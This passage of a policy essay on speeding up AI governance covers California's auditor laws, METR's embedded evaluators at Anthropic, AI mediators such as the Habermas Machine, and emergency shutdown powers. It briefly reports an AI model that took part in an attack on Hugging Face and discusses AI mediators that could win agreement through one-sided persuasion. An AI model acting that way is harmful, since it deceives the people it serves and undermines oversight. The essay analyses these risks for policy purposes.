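Governments could also leave the details of regulation to specialists who can change them without a new law. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a version of this idea. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company buys regulatory services from one of these regulators, which oversees it directly. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcomes.

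Private regulators could speed up evidence-gathering and revision, because they can pay for engineers and have a commercial reason to develop better tools. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of this work. The government still has to choose the outcomes, so deciding on values takes as long as before.

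The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* rules out competition over how well regulators achieve public goals, so regulators would compete on things like cost and convenience. For this to work, the government must be able to tell when a regulator falls short of those goals. Suppose two regulators each oversee ten companies, and the chance of a disaster is 1% a year at each company under the first regulator and 3% under the second. The chance that none of the 20 companies has a disaster in a given year is 67% (0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰). In such a year, the government would have no disasters to compare, even though one regulator allows three times the risk. It would have to test the regulators in other ways, such as planting faults to see which regulator finds them. Hadfield and Clark concede in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the approach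 won't work in all circumstances.

California has built part of such a market. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 included a commission that would have published minimum and advanced standards, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law has no commission.

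SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

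AB 1405 is stricter about who may audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check compliance with the state's AI laws. They must keep their reports for ten years, and can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

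Even this light system takes time to set up. SB 813 gave the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers, and Newsom's order moved the deadline up to May 2027. Verifiers report to the state no sooner than a year after they are designated. If officials take until the deadline, the first reports will arrive in May 2028 at the earliest, 20 months after the signing. Compute would have grown about tenfold in those 20 months. In Illinois, audits don't start until 2028.

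In November the state published recommendations that would bring the voluntary scheme much closer to a regulatory market. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of the four expert advisers. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

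### Evaluators inside companies

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can notice problems before release and doesn't have to ask for each document. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that under earlier arrangements, evaluators often got little time, little information and restricted access to models. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

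At least one embedded team had started by December 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give METR staff access similar to that of employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last restriction could matter if a design change made a model harder to monitor.

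Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is unclear whether all four of OpenAI's outside assessors had begun work by December.

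In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six evaluators can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would judge the scheme by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

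Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. CalMatters reports that the state's advisers therefore suggested that officials, instead of the companies, assign evaluations to auditors. This would weaken the pressure, because companies could no longer deny an auditor its next job over a critical report.

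Finding a problem sooner does little good if the company alone decides what to do about it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the Californian recommendations, verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. An official could then act on a warning that executives had ignored.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Weighing values usually requires people to talk to one another, which is slow and hard to do in large groups. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in *Science* on an AI mediator they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

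British participants in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the language model revised it.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. However, the human mediators were other participants, so the experiments don't show that the system was better than a professional. The system also couldn't check whether what people wrote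 was true.

Public bodies have since used AI with larger groups. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast over a million votes on about 4,000 proposals for its future, and Google's software sorted and summarised the results. The average resident voted on about 130 proposals, so AI made it practical to include far more ideas than any one person could read. The residents volunteered, though, so they may not have been typical of their neighbours.

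Citizens' assemblies avoid this problem by choosing members at random. In 2024 Belgium convened an assembly of 60 people to discuss AI, and they produced recommendations for the EU over three weekends between February and April. The assembly was quick enough to have informed the AI Act, but its organisers started it after negotiators had settled the law's main terms in December 2023.

Governments are also trying AI on their paperwork. In 2025 the British government reported that its Consult tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into themes, with results close to those of officials. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. That would be much faster than usual, but the draft would still need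 public comment and the rule could be challenged in court.

### AI that changes people's minds

An AI that helps people reach agreement could also push them towards a conclusion. In June 2026 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

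This result is a problem for AI mediators, although giving to a charity is different from deciding how to regulate AI, and people may resist persuasion more when their own interests are at stake. The Habermas Machine chose statements by predicting which ones people would endorse. A stronger model could win endorsement by representing the group's views well, or by presenting one side's view so attractively that the others give in, and the level of agreement would not show which had happened.

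Organisers could test whether AI mediators influence the outcome by giving groups with similar opinions mediators from different developers, then checking whether the groups' conclusions vary with the mediator. This test would miss a bias that all the mediators share, so a few groups should also work with a human mediator. Testing matters most when the subject is AI regulation, because the company that supplies the mediator may have a stake in the answer.

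Persuasive AI also makes open consultations easier to manipulate, since one organisation can use it to argue individually with thousands of people or write thousands of comments. Choosing members of an assembly at random limits this, because submitting more comments doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting a seat. Members may still talk to chatbots at home, just as jurors can look things up despite instructions not to.

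### Can automated checks replace deliberation?

Software can check an AI system's output as fast as the system produces it. Another way to close the gap might therefore be to use automated checks, like the gates in SAGE-X, to decide what may run, instead of having people deliberate about each new system.

Such checks can apply a value judgement quickly, but someone has to make the judgement first, and faster checks don't help with that. Suppose a chatbot receives a million legitimate questions about biology each day and 100 from people who want to make a weapon. A strict filter blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the legitimate ones, so one dangerous question gets through and 50,000 from students and researchers go unanswered. A looser filter blocks 90% and 0.1%, so ten dangerous questions get through and 1,000 legitimate ones go unanswered. Choosing between the filters means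 deciding whether stopping nine more dangerous questions is worth refusing 49,000 more legitimate ones.

Automation also does not make the choice of setting legitimate. Two companies could run identical filters, one with a setting its engineers picked and the other with a setting a legislature approved after hearing from biologists and police. Both filters would block the same questions, but only in the second case could people who were refused an answer vote out those responsible.

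Automated checks are most useful after people have deliberated, because they can apply one decision millions of times. This saves a lot of time if new cases resemble the old ones. But when a system does something its overseers never considered, an automated check will either miss it or apply a rule written for something else. The check therefore needs a way to pass unfamiliar cases to people with the authority to stop the system while they deliberate. These cases will become more common as systems change faster, so automation will do less to reduce the need for deliberation when progress is fast.

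### Vetoes and the time to think

Governments are often slow because many people can block a decision, but all this assumes they are slow because deliberation takes time. The Belgian panel needed only three weekends. Newsom's order gave Californian officials and their expert advisers 59 days to propose changes to the state's AI laws, and they finished on time. Legislators then could not introduce a bill until 7 December.

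Suppose a proposal needs the approval of four bodies, and each has an independent 70% chance of approving it in a given year. The chance that all four approve it in the same year is 24% (0.7⁴), so supporters wait about four years on average. If only two bodies had to approve it, the average wait would be about two years, even if each body spent just as long deliberating. Faster research and better mediators would make little difference unless they also made approval more likely.

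Removing vetoes also has drawbacks. Thierer quotes the lawyer Philip Howard, who points out that some permits now take a decade, while the 29-page Interstate Highway Act of 1956 led to 21,000 miles of new road in ten years. But those roads also forced around a million Americans out of their homes, and lawmakers created some of the later procedures because those residents had had so little say. Vetoes that protect people who would otherwise go unheard are part of deliberation, even when they cause delay. They are much easier to defend than vetoes that let a company put off a rule by suing over every detail.

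Sometimes a government can keep a veto but move it to a later stage. Under the Californian recommendations, officials could order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

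Whether the government should act before the hearing depends on the cost of a false alarm. If a shutdown costs $10 million a day and the court takes ten days, a false alarm costs $100 million. California's definition of a catastrophe includes an event that causes $1 billion in damage, so acting first makes sense when the chance of such an event during those ten days is above 10%. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This calculation works because the government can lift a mistaken shutdown, so it doesn't justify skipping the hearing before officials approve something they can't undo, such as the publication of a dangerous model's parameters.
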